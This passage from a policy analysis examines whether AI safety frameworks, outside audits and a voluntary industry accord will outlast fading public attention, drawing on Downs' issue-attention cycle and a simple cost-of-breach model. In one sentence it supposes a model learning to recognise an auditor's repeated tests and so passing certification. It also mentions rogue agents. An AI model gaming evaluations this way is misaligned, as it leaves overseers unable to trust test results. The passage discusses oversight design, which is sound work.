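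The FRONTIER Act might do more for the frameworks because it is the least prescriptive. Without binding federal safety standards, its independent organisations would need something to judge a company against, and the company's own framework would be an obvious choice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also reports support in both parties for making risk-based frameworks compulsory. But California's law has shown that a compulsory framework can still be weak.

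In the autumn, companies' actions and pledges changed more clearly than the text of their frameworks. By November 2026, OpenAI was offering four outside organisations far more access than the discretionary testing clause in its April 2025 framework required. Anthropic's RSP requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report, but Dario Amodei promised in September to admit outside evaluators without waiting for such a model.

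This looks like an improvement, but the companies could easily reverse it. A company can let an agreement lapse without publishing a revised framework that critics could compare with the old one. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework will be a better test of whether scrutiny has a lasting effect than the announcement of the agreements was, because it will show whether OpenAI has made the evaluators' access a commitment.

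### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the environmental movement by the economist Anthony Downs, gives a well-known account of how public interest fades. Downs called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. At first, specialists worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they feel confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost, and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some feel threatened, others become discouraged or bored, and interest declines until another issue takes its place.

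He thought the cycle was most likely when a problem does not hurt most people directly, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and when it isn't exciting enough to hold the news media's interest. Catastrophic risk from AI fits the first two conditions well. Few people have suffered from it so far, and many use AI or own shares in the companies that make it. According to the Associated Press, Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market. If new safeguards made popular products slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests, more people would notice the downsides of safety measures.

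The risk fits the third condition less well, because rogue agents make dramatic news and another incident could start the cycle again. The 2028 presidential election may also keep the subject alive. Hashim expects AI to be an important issue in the campaign, though editing an AI newsletter may bias that view. Advocacy groups are also trying to prolong public interest. One group, Irreplaceable, has just started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

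Interest in AI can also remain high while the subject changes. In December, AI received plenty of attention, but very little of it concerned safety frameworks. Congress held heated hearings about Nvidia and the possible diversion of its chips to China. Nvidia signed the accord, but the senators discussed export controls, and most of the companies with capability thresholds were not involved. Crowell & Moring suggest that the outgoing Congress might act on chip exports.

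Downs also observed that institutions created while interest is high almost always outlast it. Reformers therefore have a reason to hurry, because they have to pass a law during the alarm but can carry it out afterwards. The state laws on safety frameworks should survive a fall in interest, since someone would have to win a vote to repeal or override them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so the laws may also gain new enforcers.

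The accord has much less protection. It depends on a president who prefers "self-policing" and on companies that have promised to "aim" for some of its goals. If public interest falls, a company could miss a deadline without anyone in the White House wanting to challenge it. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators are more specific, but they too last only as long as OpenAI wants them.

Timing is a problem for the bills in Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its measures would not begin until December 2028. Officials would be working out the details long after the break-in at Hugging Face, when the companies would still be paying close attention but the public might not be.

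### Why audits can outlast attention, and how they become routine

Press coverage puts pressure on a company in two ways. It makes people more likely to discover a broken promise, and it makes the discovery more damaging. Suppose that $p$ is the chance that someone discovers a breach, $R_t$ is the damage to the company's reputation at time $t$, and $F$ is a legal penalty. The expected cost of breaking the promise is then

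$$C_t = p\,(R_t + F).$$

When the press loses interest, $R_t$ falls, and $p$ falls too if only journalists were looking. An independent auditor keeps $p$ from falling because the auditor's job is to look, even when public attention fades. A duty to report incidents also keeps $p$ from falling, because it gives the company a deadline and makes silence itself a breach. Regular reports also let readers compare each one with the last, as with the pollution figures.

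But discovering breaches may not be enough. The accord carries no legal penalty, so $F$ is zero, and as public interest fades and $R_t$ falls, a breach does the company less harm, however good the auditors are. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had a regulator's backing. An auditor of an AI company would need an equivalent, such as a regulator that receives the findings or an insurer that charges more after a bad report.

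Even an audit backed by a penalty can become a routine that nobody learns from. One cause is the choice of standard, because a company audited on whether it has a procedure will produce one, as the chemical industry did under Responsible Care. Karnofsky's warning about employees who satisfy the wording of a rule applies to audits as much as to frameworks.

Another cause is that the tests go out of date. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* for Scientific American that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. An auditor who repeats last year's tests could certify a model that has learned to recognise them.

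The auditor may also lack independence, particularly if the company chooses and pays it. Karnofsky describes a subtler problem at Anthropic, where many employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company's work. In February he was still unsure which organisations could do the job, and government agencies seemed unlikely to want to give opinions publicly on individual companies. An auditor from outside the AI safety community might be more independent but would probably know less about the risks.

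The accord could help by creating demand for auditors. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic encourage new auditors by promising to work with them, and now six large companies each need one. But the companies had only four weeks from the meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors, which favours those who are already available over those who would ask for more time or access. None of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to publish what its auditor or board finds.
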